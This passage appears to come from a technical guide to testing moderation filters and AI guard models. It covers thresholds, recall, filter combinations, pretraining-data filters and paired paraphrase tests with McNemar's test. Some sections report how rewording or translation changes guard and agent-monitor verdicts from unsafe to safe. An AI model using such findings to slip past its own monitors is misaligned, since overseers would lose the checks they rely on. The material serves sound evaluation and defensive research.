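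The services are also old now. The researchers ran the tests between March and August 2024, using an OpenAI model from March 2023 and a Google model from August 2023. The other companies gave no date for theirs. OpenAI now offers a newer service, Omni-Moderation. Jigsaw is retiring Perspective, which handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. Chance and Chang list Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard among its likely successors.

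### How newer models do

Paschalides and colleagues compared all three designs on HateCheck and on Dynamic, a collection of texts that people wrote specifically to fool hate speech classifiers. CoPE is a guard model that takes a written policy, and both GPT models received each collection's definition of hate speech. The figures are macro-F1:

| Model | Dynamic | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT trained on social media comments | 0.43 | 0.27 |
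| DistilBERT trained on HateXplain | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| CoPE | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.90 | 0.98 |

This is strong evidence that current language models handle unfamiliar wording far better than older encoders trained on other data. The evidence is weaker for euphemisms and codes because both collections also contain overt hate. These public test sets may also have been in the models' training data.

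Classifiers with similar macro-F1 scores can have very different miss rates. On HateXplain, Luna missed 6% of hateful posts, but about half its flags were wrong. Sol missed 22%, and 36% of its flags were wrong.

Giving a model a written definition doesn't reliably help. Paschalides and colleagues tested CoPE and six model configurations that choose among fixed answers, with and without each collection's definition. Agreement with the human labels rose significantly in 8 of 28 comparisons, fell in 8, and showed no clear change in 12. In some cases, the definition changed more than a fifth of the verdicts. CoPE, which was designed to follow written policies, did worse with the definition on three of the four collections.

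Results on real posts have been more modest. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) gave eight open models a widely used definition of antisemitism and 11,315 tweets, 17% of which people had labelled antisemitic. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached an F1 of 0.66 for antisemitic tweets. Prompts that told the models to check for sarcasm, coded language and quotation worked better than a simple request for a verdict. Some models also failed to give a usable answer. Gemma 12B gave none for 15% of tweets across the prompts, and an operator who let those tweets through would miss more antisemitic ones.

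Language models can still react to individual words rather than meaning. The models that Patel and colleagues tested flagged some tweets merely because they contained offensive or stereotypical terms, or even typos that looked like slurs. Fasching and Lelkes, in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems and found that the verdict on a text depended heavily on which system judged it. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where they work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation service from Mistral flagged slurs even in positive sentences, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. All these models are at least a year old, so newer ones may do better.

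### Three causes of a miss

A classifier may miss a harmful message because it doesn't recognise the meaning. It may also recognise the meaning but give it a score below the threshold. Or the written policy may not cover the message, in which case the classifier is doing what the policy asks. A tester can tell these apart by scoring two other texts alongside the missed message: the same message in plain words, and a harmless message with similar wording. With a threshold of 0.65, the scores might look like this:

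| Cause | Plain version | Missed message | Harmless message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning not recognised | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Score below the threshold | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Not covered by the policy | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The plain version shows whether the filter acts on this kind of content. If the plain version passes too, people should check whether the policy covers the message, because the classifier may be applying the policy badly. The harmless message provides a baseline. A score of 0.50 suggests some recognition only if similar harmless messages score much lower. The tester needs many trios because a single one can mislead. If the missed messages score no higher on average than their harmless counterparts, the classifier isn't recognising the meaning.

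The 2024 results suggest that miss rates depend on both recognition and thresholds. OpenAI's service separated hateful from harmless texts about equally well in HateXplain and ToxiGen, with an AUC of 87% on both. But its scores were generally lower on ToxiGen, where it missed about 54% of hateful texts, compared with 9% on HateXplain, and falsely flagged 6% of harmless ones, compared with 41%. Most of the difference in miss rate is therefore probably due to the threshold.

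Perspective had an AUC of 83% on ToxiGen, and Microsoft's service had 67%. If the scores of hateful and harmless texts follow bell curves of equal width, Perspective would have missed about 25% of the hateful texts instead of 75% with a lower threshold, but it would also have flagged about 25% of the harmless ones. Under the same assumption, the threshold that makes Microsoft's two error rates equal would leave both at about 38%, so its main problem was probably that its scores separated hateful from harmless texts poorly.

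A single threshold can also affect groups differently. According to PsyPost's report on the study by Fasching and Lelkes, a system may flag almost any negative statement about one group but flag only much more aggressive language about another.

Policy gaps are common because many policies cover only some kinds of abuse. HateCheck counts abuse as hate only when it targets a protected group, or a person for belonging to one. "You inspire me to fall asleep" is an insult but not hate speech, so a filter that uses this definition is right to allow it. Missing it would still be a mistake for Perspective, which also scored insults and general toxicity.

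Paschalides and colleagues suggest separating policy gaps from model errors by having people label the same texts under several definitions and also label each criterion separately. When they split the definition for Dynamic into questions, such as whether the abuse was intentional, and combined the answers with a fixed rule, the share of hateful texts that a model called Laya caught fell from 55% to 28%. This was most often because it answered that the abuse wasn't intentional. Human labels for intent would show whether those answers were wrong.

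Asking a language model to explain its verdict is a weaker test. Chance and Chang asked models whether slurs in 300 posts were derogatory or reclaimed, meaning used with pride or affection by the group they target. When the prompt defined the two uses, the models repeated the prompt's vocabulary in their explanations for both verdicts. If a system returns only a verdict and no score, the tester can run the same message many times and use the share of runs that flag it as a rough score, unless the model gives the same answer every time.

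Each cause needs a different fix. Lowering the threshold catches messages that the classifier partly recognises. For messages it doesn't recognise at all, a lower threshold mostly adds false alarms, and the classifier needs better training examples or a more capable model. Fixing a policy gap requires changing the policy's wording, which can have side effects. When Chance and Chang instructed ShieldGemma that reclaimed slurs were allowed, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, making it more likely to miss real abuse.

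## Keyword filters and semantic classifiers on the same text

On samples of Civil Comments, Perspective's recall was 79%, compared with 33% for the ten keywords of Wei and colleagues. This comparison is rough because the two studies drew different samples, and one counted toxic comments while the other counted hateful ones. Perspective's recall on ToxiGen was only 25%, but that doesn't show that the keywords work better, because ToxiGen's implicit hate contains few words that a keyword list could match.

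### What a fair comparison needs

To compare two filters fairly, a tester runs both on the same items, judges both against the same definition of harm, and sets both to the same false-alarm rate or the same number of flags. The tester also reports results separately for explicit, paraphrased and coded messages.

Suppose the messaging service tries a keyword list and a classifier on the same day's messages. The list catches 200 of the 500 harmful messages and the classifier catches 350, so their recall is 40% and 70%. But the list produces 50 false alarms and the classifier produces 650. If the service raises the classifier's threshold until it also produces 50 false alarms, the classifier catches 200 harmful messages, as many as the list.

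Recall can change this much in real tests too. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports one guard model's recall on 105 harmful requests at several thresholds. The guard caught none of the requests at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary chatbot conversations, and 68% at one that flagged 10%.

A score of 0.5 may be rare for one classifier and common for another, so giving both the same threshold doesn't make them comparable. *Gate AI* (2026), a security vendor's benchmark report, matches false-alarm rates on each dataset instead. The report acknowledges that its results are slightly inflated because the vendor chose each threshold using the same texts it then scored. Testers can avoid this by setting the threshold on one set of harmless messages and measuring performance on another.

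Keyword lists have no threshold that a tester can adjust to match false-alarm rates across filters, and *Poly-Guard* (2025) notes that many commercial services return a verdict without a score. A tester can still report recall alongside the false-alarm rate, but one such filter is clearly better than another only if it has both higher recall and a lower false-alarm rate.

If moderators can read 250 messages a day, an operator may prefer to set each filter to flag exactly 250. The filter that catches more harmful messages then necessarily raises fewer false alarms.

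The catch rate also depends on how harm is defined. If 100 of the 500 harmful messages are drug adverts, and the list only covers insults and threats, its 200 catches are 40% of all harmful messages but 50% of those it was meant to find. The 40% shows how well the list protects users, while the 50% shows how well it detects insults and threats. Comparing the list's 40% with another filter's 50% is meaningless if the two figures use different definitions of harm.

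Even with all this held equal, a single recall figure can hide large differences. At 50 false alarms each, the invented service's results might look like this:

| Wording | Harmful messages | Caught by list | Caught by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 250 | 185 | 130 |
| Paraphrased | 150 | 10 | 60 |
| Coded | 100 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 500 | 200 | 200 |

The filters tie only because half the messages are explicit. With 100 explicit, 300 paraphrased and 100 coded messages, the same catch rates would give the list 20% recall and the classifier 36%. Classifiers also differ in how well they catch each kind of message. *HatePrototypes* (2025) tested two guard models on separate collections of explicit and implicit hate, and concluded that one, BLOOMz-Guard, was biased towards explicit hate.

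### The June 2026 audit of pretraining filters

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters for AI training data over the same sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The sentences all mention people's gender or region of origin. Two of the filters are word lists, Hatebase for slurs and Shutterstock for sexual vocabulary. The other two are classifiers. Dolma's toxicity classifier was trained on comments labelled by Jigsaw, and HateBERT was trained on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse.

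At least one filter flagged each of 72,659 sentences, and none flagged another 257,210. The paper gives a total of 308,308, which doesn't match the sum of these counts. The researchers then ran three guard models on the sentences: Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge, which came out of academic research.

Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Chance agreement can be high. For example, two filters that each flag a random 5% of sentences will agree on 90.5% of them.

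The four filters can't have agreed closely, because they flagged very different numbers of sentences. Among sentences mentioning men, Shutterstock flagged 47.3%, Dolma 23.5%, Hatebase 6.0% and HateBERT 0.1%. Even if Shutterstock had flagged every sentence Hatebase flagged, the kappa between these two word lists would be only 0.13. The kappa between the two classifiers, Dolma and HateBERT, could not exceed 0.01.

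Shutterstock, a list of sexual words, had a kappa of about 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, and 0.25 with Llama Guard. The other three filters, including both trained classifiers, agreed only weakly with every guard. This suggests that the subject a filter looks for mattered more than whether it matches words or scores meaning. Thresholds probably mattered too. The researchers used each classifier's default, and at its default, HateBERT flagged too little text to agree with anything. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, but Llama Guard had only 0.30 to 0.34 with those two.

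Of the 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters flagged, each guard judged between 3,921 and 10,800 (1.5% to 4.2%) to be unsafe. Many of these verdicts were about subjects that the filters don't cover. Intellectual property and privacy made up 68.6% of Llama Guard's verdicts, and Qwen3Guard's most common categories were non-violent illegal acts (24.0%) and politically sensitive topics (22.8%). MD-Judge's verdicts are more relevant because it put 75.1% of them (2,948 sentences) under "representation and toxicity", which Hatebase, Dolma and HateBERT also target.

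Those 2,948 are one model's classifications, not confirmed misses. Two linguistics students read 500 of the audit's sentences and decided which to remove. They would have kept 91.3% of what the guards flagged and 88.5% of what the filters flagged. If the 91.3% rate also held for the 2,948, only about 260 would be real misses. This estimate is very rough because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students also agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.46), and the researchers had asked them to weigh the downsides of keeping and removing text rather than to judge toxicity.

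Disagreement alone doesn't show which system is wrong. An advert for cannabis sweets passed all four filters, while Llama Guard and MD-Judge classified it as unsafe. An annotator agreed that it might encourage drug use, though none of the filters is meant to detect drug adverts. A complaint about immigration and Democratic voter registration also passed all four filters, and all three guards flagged it, but the annotators wanted to keep it as a political opinion. Judging from the verdicts alone, the filters would seem to have made a worse mistake on the complaint than on the advert, because more guards flagged it.

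Agreement between filters doesn't show that their flags are correct either. Shutterstock flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central America, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%. Stranisci and colleagues see this as a sign that the systems over-flag text about marginalised groups. They may be right, but Shutterstock's figure only means that nearly all these sentences contained a word from its sexual vocabulary. If many came from pornographic pages, the systems may have been reacting to sexual content rather than to the region. People would have to label the sentences to find out.

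### Combining two filters

An operator with two filters can flag a message when either filter flags it, or only when both do. Suppose a keyword list has a recall of 33% and a classifier has a recall of 70%. If their misses are independent, the classifier misses 30% of harmful messages whether or not the list caught them. Flagging on either filter then misses 0.67 × 0.30, or about 20%, of harmful messages. Requiring both catches 0.33 × 0.70, or about 23%, and misses about 77%.

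The two filters' misses are probably seldom independent, because plain threats are easier for both to catch and disguised ones are harder for both. Suppose half the harmful messages are explicit and half are disguised. The keyword list catches 60% of the explicit messages and 6% of the disguised ones, while the classifier catches 95% and 45%. Their overall recalls are still 33% and 70%. But if the misses are independent within each half, the combined system now misses 27% of all harmful messages when it flags on either filter, and 70% when it requires both.

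| How the catches overlap | Miss rate, either filter | Miss rate, both required |
|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 0% | 97% |
| Independent misses | 20% | 77% |
| Explicit and disguised halves | 27% | 70% |
| Classifier catches everything the list catches | 30% | 67% |

In the last row, the miss rate is the same as the classifier's alone when a flag from either filter is enough, and the same as the list's alone when both must flag the text. The two miss rates always add up to 97% because greater overlap between the filters raises the first by as much as it lowers the second.

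The rule for combining the two filters also affects the number of false alarms. If the keyword list produces 50 and the classifier 650, flagging text that either one flags produces between 650 and 700, while flagging only text that both flag produces at most 50. Adding a list to a classifier is therefore only worthwhile if the combination catches more harmful text than the classifier alone would with its threshold lowered to produce the same number of false alarms.

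Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a small fine-tuned classifier to remove text about weapons of mass destruction from training data, then trained models on what remained. They compared how much weapons-related knowledge and how much ordinary scientific knowledge the models lost at different thresholds. This trade-off did not consistently improve when they also removed documents containing many names from a list of dangerous entities. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifier already caught much of what the list caught, as in the last row of the table.

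Chen and colleagues also tried adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written definition of harm, as a second step. Claude had done best on synthetic test documents, with an F1 of 0.96 compared with 0.94 for the fine-tuned classifier. But on real training data, the two-step filter did worse than the classifier alone, and models trained on the data it filtered scored slightly higher on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. Testing two filters on the same items doesn't help much if those items are unlike the text the filters will be used on.

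### A blocklist followed by a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data with a blocklist and then a classifier. They wanted to prevent a language model from learning biology that could help someone make a bioweapon, and used less dangerous related knowledge as a stand-in. Their blocklist has 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from research papers. About 91% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data without further checks. The rest go to ModernBERT, an encoder fine-tuned to recognise the unwanted knowledge, which scores each document in parts. If any part scores above a threshold, the whole document is removed.

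O'Brien and colleagues published precision and recall for the blocklist, but not for ModernBERT:

| Documents used to test the blocklist | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly research papers and rewritten versions of them | 58.28% | 98.02% |
| The same, plus web documents | 44.02% | 98.21% |

The web documents can't show what the blocklist misses, because the researchers took them from documents it had already flagged. Adding them could only raise its recall. They are more useful for estimating precision. The researchers had the language model Llama 3.3 label about 75,000 of them, and it found the unwanted knowledge in only about 11%. If the sample was representative and Llama's labels were right, almost nine in ten of the blocklist's flags on web text were false alarms.

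ModernBERT is used to reduce these false alarms. In the shorter final stage of training, the blocklist flagged 9.36% of documents. ModernBERT cleared nearly half of them, so the pipeline removed 4.96%. But ModernBERT could also clear some documents that did contain the unwanted knowledge, and it wasn't run on the ones the blocklist had missed. The pipeline therefore removes a document only if both filters flag it. If ModernBERT caught 95% of the unwanted documents it received, total recall would be 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%, and the miss rate would rise from 2% to about 7%.

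To limit such misses, the researchers set ModernBERT's threshold at 0.0105. With a threshold of 0.5, the pipeline removed 2.02% of documents in the final stage. The low threshold left many false alarms in place. Both filters flagged, for example, a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19.

The researchers accepted this because false alarms did little damage. In a summary of EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* project, they write that removing about 10% of the training data had little effect on most benchmarks, and that filtering too little is now a more common concern for them than filtering too much. That reasoning would hardly justify deleting 10% of users' posts on a social network.

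Any extra misses from ModernBERT had no clear effect on what the model learned. On multiple-choice questions about the unwanted biology, where guessing would give 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%. A model filtered with the blocklist alone scored 34.7%, and one that also used ModernBERT in the final stage scored 33.9%. On questions without visible answer choices, the blocklist-only model scored lower than the one that also used ModernBERT, at 24.4% compared with 26.8%. O'Brien and colleagues infer from the low scores that their filters' recall was high enough. They did not measure recall on the training data because labelling enough documents would have been too difficult.

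This design is particularly vulnerable to rewording. If a document explains the same biology in everyday language, the blocklist lets it through and ModernBERT never evaluates it. The rewritten papers in the test set test this only weakly, because they were lectures, exams and articles based on technical papers and probably kept many of the technical terms.

The alternative is to run ModernBERT on every document. Running it on only the flagged documents took about 0.25% as much computation as training the model. Running it on every document would have taken about 3%, assuming the others were equally long. ModernBERT could then have caught some reworded documents, but it would also have had about ten times as many documents on which to raise false alarms.

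## Testing with paraphrases of the same message

A paired test isolates the effect of wording by running the filter on two wordings of the same message. Comparing the filter's results on two collections of different messages doesn't isolate it, because the collections may also differ in subject, source or labelling.

The tester collects harmful messages and paraphrases each one. People then check that every paraphrase has the same meaning as the original and is still harmful. Finally, the tester runs the filter on the originals and the paraphrases with the same threshold and compares the verdicts.

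The original messages should resemble real harmful ones. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that widely used safety datasets rely too heavily on words with overtly negative connotations. A filter's recall on those datasets is therefore probably higher than its recall on real traffic.

### Comparing the verdicts

Suppose the messaging service tests its filter on 200 harmful messages and one paraphrase of each:

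| | Paraphrase caught | Paraphrase missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original caught | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Original missed | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The filter misses 30% of the originals and 50% of the paraphrases. Of the 140 originals it catches, it misses the paraphrases of 50, or 36%. This is the chance that a message the filter would have caught gets through when reworded.

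The 36% reflects only losses, where the filter caught the original but missed the paraphrase. If the filter had also caught 50 of the 60 paraphrases whose originals it missed, the figure would still be 36%, but the overall miss rate would be 30% for both originals and paraphrases. A tester should therefore report the whole table.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference between the two overall miss rates. It ignores the 90 pairs that the filter caught both times and the 50 it missed both times, since they don't favour either wording. If rewording made no difference on average, each of the other 60 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test compares b, the number of pairs where the filter caught only the original, with c, the number where it caught only the paraphrase:

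z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here z is 40 / √60, or about 5.2. Chance alone would produce a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time, and one as extreme as 5.2 less than once in a million tests.

The formula is less reliable when few pairs differ. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives a medical example in which 8 pairs differ, 7 in one direction and 1 in the other. The formula puts the p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if there were no real difference, at 0.034. The exact value, found by counting the possible outcomes of 8 coin tosses, is 2 × 9/256, or 0.070. A compromise called the mid-p test subtracts the probability of the observed split, 8/256, from this and gives 0.039.

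Fagerland and colleagues compared these versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no real difference. A test at the 5% level should wrongly report a difference at most 5% of the time. The formula's false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never exceeded 5.4%. The exact version's rate never exceeded 3.7%, but a test this conservative needs more pairs to detect a real difference. They recommend the mid-p test, which kept the rate below 5% in every scenario and needed almost as few pairs as the formula.

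The tester should also report the size of the difference with a confidence interval, because a small p-value doesn't mean the effect is large. In the invented test, the miss rate rises by 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 13 to 27. Two unrelated samples of 200 messages each, with the same miss rates, would give a wider interval of about 11 to 29.

### Verdicts that change without any rewording

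Some filters give different verdicts on the same text when run twice. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 label about 60,000 news comments for toxicity twice, and 2.4% of the verdicts changed in the second run. Testers who compare verdicts on a message and its paraphrase would count such changes as effects of rewording unless they measured them separately.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards that check an AI agent's actions. They took 1,220 recorded actions and changed only the user's request that had led to each one. They used six English rewordings, including one with typing errors and one written by a person, and a placebo version that differed from the original only in its spacing.

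The guard based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, changed 14.9% of its verdicts after the human rewording. But it changed 12.7% after the placebo, so the wording probably accounts for only about 2 percentage points. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) makes a similar correction by subtracting the rate at which identical reruns disagree, and calls the result the excess flip rate.

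Averaged over the six rewordings, each general-purpose model changed its verdicts at most 1.4 points more often than with the placebo. The largest effect was 3.5 points, for ShieldAgent, a model trained specifically to judge agents. Rewording significantly reduced recall in only one case, by 1.3 points.

These small effects don't show that the guards can recognise disguised harm, because the action they judged stayed the same. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate guard, gave identical verdicts even when the researchers removed the user's request, so rewording the request could hardly have changed them.

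### Six guard models and their flip rates

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, reworded the text the guard models judged. They used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to answer prompts from ToxiGen and then paraphrase its answers. The same model checked whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and the researchers discarded those that failed.

They then ran six guard models on the answers and paraphrases. The models' scores run from 0 for unsafe to 1 for safe, with a threshold of 0.5. The researchers measured the label flip rate, which is the share of originals for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict. They calculated it separately for three ranges of the original's score:

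| Guard model | Unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25 to 0.75) | Safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

High rates in the ambiguous range are unsurprising, since a small change in score can move an answer across the threshold. The rates in the unsafe range are more worrying. For example, half of the answers that Llama Guard 3 8B confidently scored as unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it scored as safe. These rates may be based on few answers, however, since several match fractions with small denominators, such as 5/14 for 35.7% and 17/32 for 53.1%.

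Some of the flips may also come from paraphrases that changed the meaning. One listed pair rewords "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access", a weaker demand. Llama Guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90, and at least part of that rise seems justified.

The researchers tested Qwen's judgment of equivalence on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The paper's main text reports precision above 90% on highly similar pairs. But the appendix gives 64% at the similarity level the researchers used, so about a third of the pairs Qwen accepted weren't similar enough. Precision reached 92% only when they also required Qwen to be at least 98% confident, which excluded more than nine in ten of the truly similar pairs.

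Precision may have been higher on the actual paraphrases, because only a quarter of the benchmark pairs were similar enough to count. If 80% of Qwen's paraphrases had kept the original meaning, the same error rates would give a precision of about 96%. That estimate could be too high, since a model that distorts a sentence while paraphrasing it may also fail to detect the distortion.

### Why a flip rate is not a miss rate

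Calculating a miss rate requires knowing which texts are harmful, but Pinneri and Louizos grouped the answers by the guard models' own scores. A flip in a guard's verdict between paraphrases is therefore not always a miss. If a guard wrongly flags a harmless answer with a score of 0.1 and then passes a paraphrase of it, the flip corrects a false alarm. A guard can also miss a harmful answer and all its paraphrases without any flips, by giving them all a score of 0.9.

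Rewording harmless text can also change a filter's verdict from safe to unsafe, which is a false alarm rather than a miss. One guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41.

The flip rate also depends on how many paraphrases the tester tries, because one flip is enough for an original to count. If each paraphrase has an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, the chance that at least one of n paraphrases does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

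| Paraphrases per original | Label flip rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

In practice, flips are probably not independent, because some originals are much closer to the threshold than others. Suppose a tenth of the originals are borderline and each of their paraphrases has a 50% chance of flipping, while paraphrases of the rest never flip. The average chance per paraphrase is still 5%, but ten paraphrases give a flip rate of only about 10%. A tester should therefore report both the number of paraphrases and the share of individual paraphrases that flip.

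For the same reason, ten paraphrases of one message provide less evidence than paraphrases of ten messages. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's 1,220 actions came from only 58 distinct requests. When they translated one of these requests into Turkish, the share of its 26 actions that a guard blocked rose from 12% to 92%. They warn that their confidence intervals don't account for this clustering and so are probably too narrow. A simple solution is to use one randomly chosen paraphrase per original in McNemar's test.

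### Training guards to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guard models to score paraphrases more consistently, without using human labels. They calculated a target score for each set of paraphrases and adjusted the model to score each paraphrase closer to that target.

When the researchers used the average score as the target, the models changed their verdicts less often, but largely because they scored nearly everything as safer. Their accuracy on BeaverTails, a collection of chatbot answers that people had labelled for safety, fell by about 1 point. A filter that passes everything would have a flip rate of zero but a miss rate of 100%.

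The same problem occurs outside content filtering. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images. The model with the lowest flip rate, 1.5%, was consistent mostly because its answers didn't depend on the image.

The method that Pinneri and Louizos recommend usually sets a more cautious target. If a few paraphrases score as much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile of the scores, so that those few don't raise it. If a few score as much less safe, the target is the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetrical, it is the 40th. With this method, accuracy on BeaverTails rose by 1 to 3 points for five of the six models and barely changed for the sixth.

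The paper's main result is that the average flip rate fell by about 58% after training, from 36% to 15%. This average weights the three score ranges equally, regardless of how many answers each contains. Before training, Llama Guard 3 8B had an average flip rate of 44.5%, but if 98% of the answers had been in its safe range and 1% in each of the others, only 1.6% of all answers would have flipped.

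The average flip rate can fall even when no verdict changes. The researchers tried temperature scaling, which moves all of a model's scores either towards 0.5 or away from it, without moving any across it. For ShieldGemma 9B, the scores moved towards 0.5, and the average flip rate fell from 29.8% to 1.1%. Every verdict stayed the same, but many answers moved into different score ranges.

Splitting the answers at the 0.5 threshold avoids this problem. Averaged over the six models, the flip rate for answers scored as unsafe fell from 68% to 45%, an improvement of about a third rather than 58%. For answers scored as safe, the flip rate rose in five of the six models, for example from 0.8% to 3.6% for ShieldGemma 2B. Without human labels, it isn't clear whether these new flips are false alarms or harmful paraphrases that the model now catches.

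### Paraphrasing models can soften the message

Language models can easily produce paraphrases, but they may make the text less harmful. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 23,347 web sentences containing slang, slurs and other sensitive expressions. They asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each one three times, without telling it to make the language milder. The model refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests.

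The researchers recruited ten native English speakers with experience in linguistics to label a sample of 1,250 originals and one paraphrase of each. The experts sorted the sentences into four categories without knowing which were paraphrases, and two experts saw each sentence. The results show how often a paraphrase stayed in its original's category:

| Category of original | Paraphrases in the same category |
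|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% |
| Informal | 51.8% |
| Derogatory | 37.9% |
| Taboo | 15.6% |

Most of the changes made the language milder. For derogatory originals, 58.9% of the paraphrases were informal or formal, and for taboo originals, 51.6% were informal. The researchers checked this shift with Bowker's test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two categories, and found that it was very unlikely to be due to chance.

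This is strong evidence that GPT-4o-mini softened the language, but weaker evidence that it removed the harm, because the categories describe tone and a polite sentence can still be a threat. A sentence with a taboo word may also have been harmless before it was reworded. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models may soften text to a different degree.

Softening makes a filter appear to miss more than it does. Suppose the messaging service had skipped the human check on the paraphrases of its 140 caught messages. The filter passes 50 of them, an apparent miss rate of 36%. Reviewers then read all 140 and find that 40 are no longer harmful:

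| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No longer harmful | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 90 | 50 | 140 |

The true miss rate for this set is 20 of 100, or 20%. The reviewers need to read the flagged paraphrases as well as the passed ones. If they had read only the 50 passed ones, they would have removed 30 harmless paraphrases but kept the 10 harmless ones that the filter flagged, and the miss rate would have been too low, at 20 of 110, or 18%.

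People can also change a text's meaning by accident when they reword it. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people replaced words in texts, trying to change a sentiment classifier's verdict without changing the sentiment. They changed the verdict about half the time, but other people judged that only 58% of those texts had kept their sentiment. For the rest, the classifier's new verdict may have been correct. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) corrects for this by counting a changed verdict as an error only if human annotators confirm that the meaning is the same.

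### What the reviewers should check

Reviewers need to judge separately whether a paraphrase is still harmful and whether it means the same thing. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of reworded texts for testing classifiers, used a check that covers only the first question. Workers rated the toxicity of reworded abusive texts from 1 to 5, and a text still counted as abusive if its median rating was above 3. A text could pass this check even if the rewording had turned one insult into a different one. The filter might then classify the text differently because of the new content rather than the new wording.

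Ferrara and colleagues' procedure is a good model for the first question. Reviewers who don't know which version is the original can't simply assume that the paraphrase has the same label. But they should apply the filter's own policy rather than judge tone. Reviewers have to see both versions together to compare their meanings, so that check should come second. It also requires reviewers who understand both versions, and such reviewers are harder to find when a message uses a code known only to insiders.

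Another language model used for the check may miss the softening. Ferrara and colleagues tried six open models, which agreed with the experts on only 35% to 52% of sentences. Several detected much less softening than the experts did.

The tester should also report how many paraphrases the reviewers rejected. If a model softens the most abusive messages most often, dropping the rejected paraphrases leaves a milder set of messages than the original. People could rewrite those paraphrases to keep the messages in the test.

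### Paraphrases that keep the tone

When testers try to preserve tone, the effect of paraphrasing can be fairly small. Yue and Vance had Claude Sonnet 5.5 paraphrase news comments that address someone as "you", keeping their meaning, tone and level of politeness. Haiku and Sonnet then judged the comments. On those that human raters had called toxic, the miss rates were:

| Version | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
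|---|---|---|
| As written | 26.0% | 21.2% |
| Paraphrased, still using "you" | 29.8% | 23.6% |
| Paraphrased in the third person | 39.8% | 32.2% |

Ordinary paraphrasing raised the miss rate by only 2 to 4 points, and some of that increase could be due to softening that remained in the paraphrases. The samples also differ slightly because Yue and Vance left out cases where Sonnet refused to write a paraphrase.

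Switching to the third person had a larger effect, adding another 9 to 10 points. Some of these extra misses may not be mistakes, since insulting someone directly can be worse than insulting a person who isn't in the conversation. But the pronoun also affected the models' labels when it shouldn't have mattered. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they".

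*Cross-National Information Attacks* (2026) found similarly small effects in Korean. The researchers had GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini paraphrase 1,000 news comments, then ran a classifier that identifies the emotions in a comment and whom it praises or condemns. The paraphrases shared almost no word sequences with the originals, but the classifier's macro-F1 fell only from 0.84 to between 0.81 and 0.82. When they told the paraphrasing models which attitudes to preserve, macro-F1 was 0.84 to 0.85. The first paraphrases may have lost some of the original attitudes, though the extra instructions could also have made the models express those attitudes more plainly.

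## Testing with euphemisms and codes

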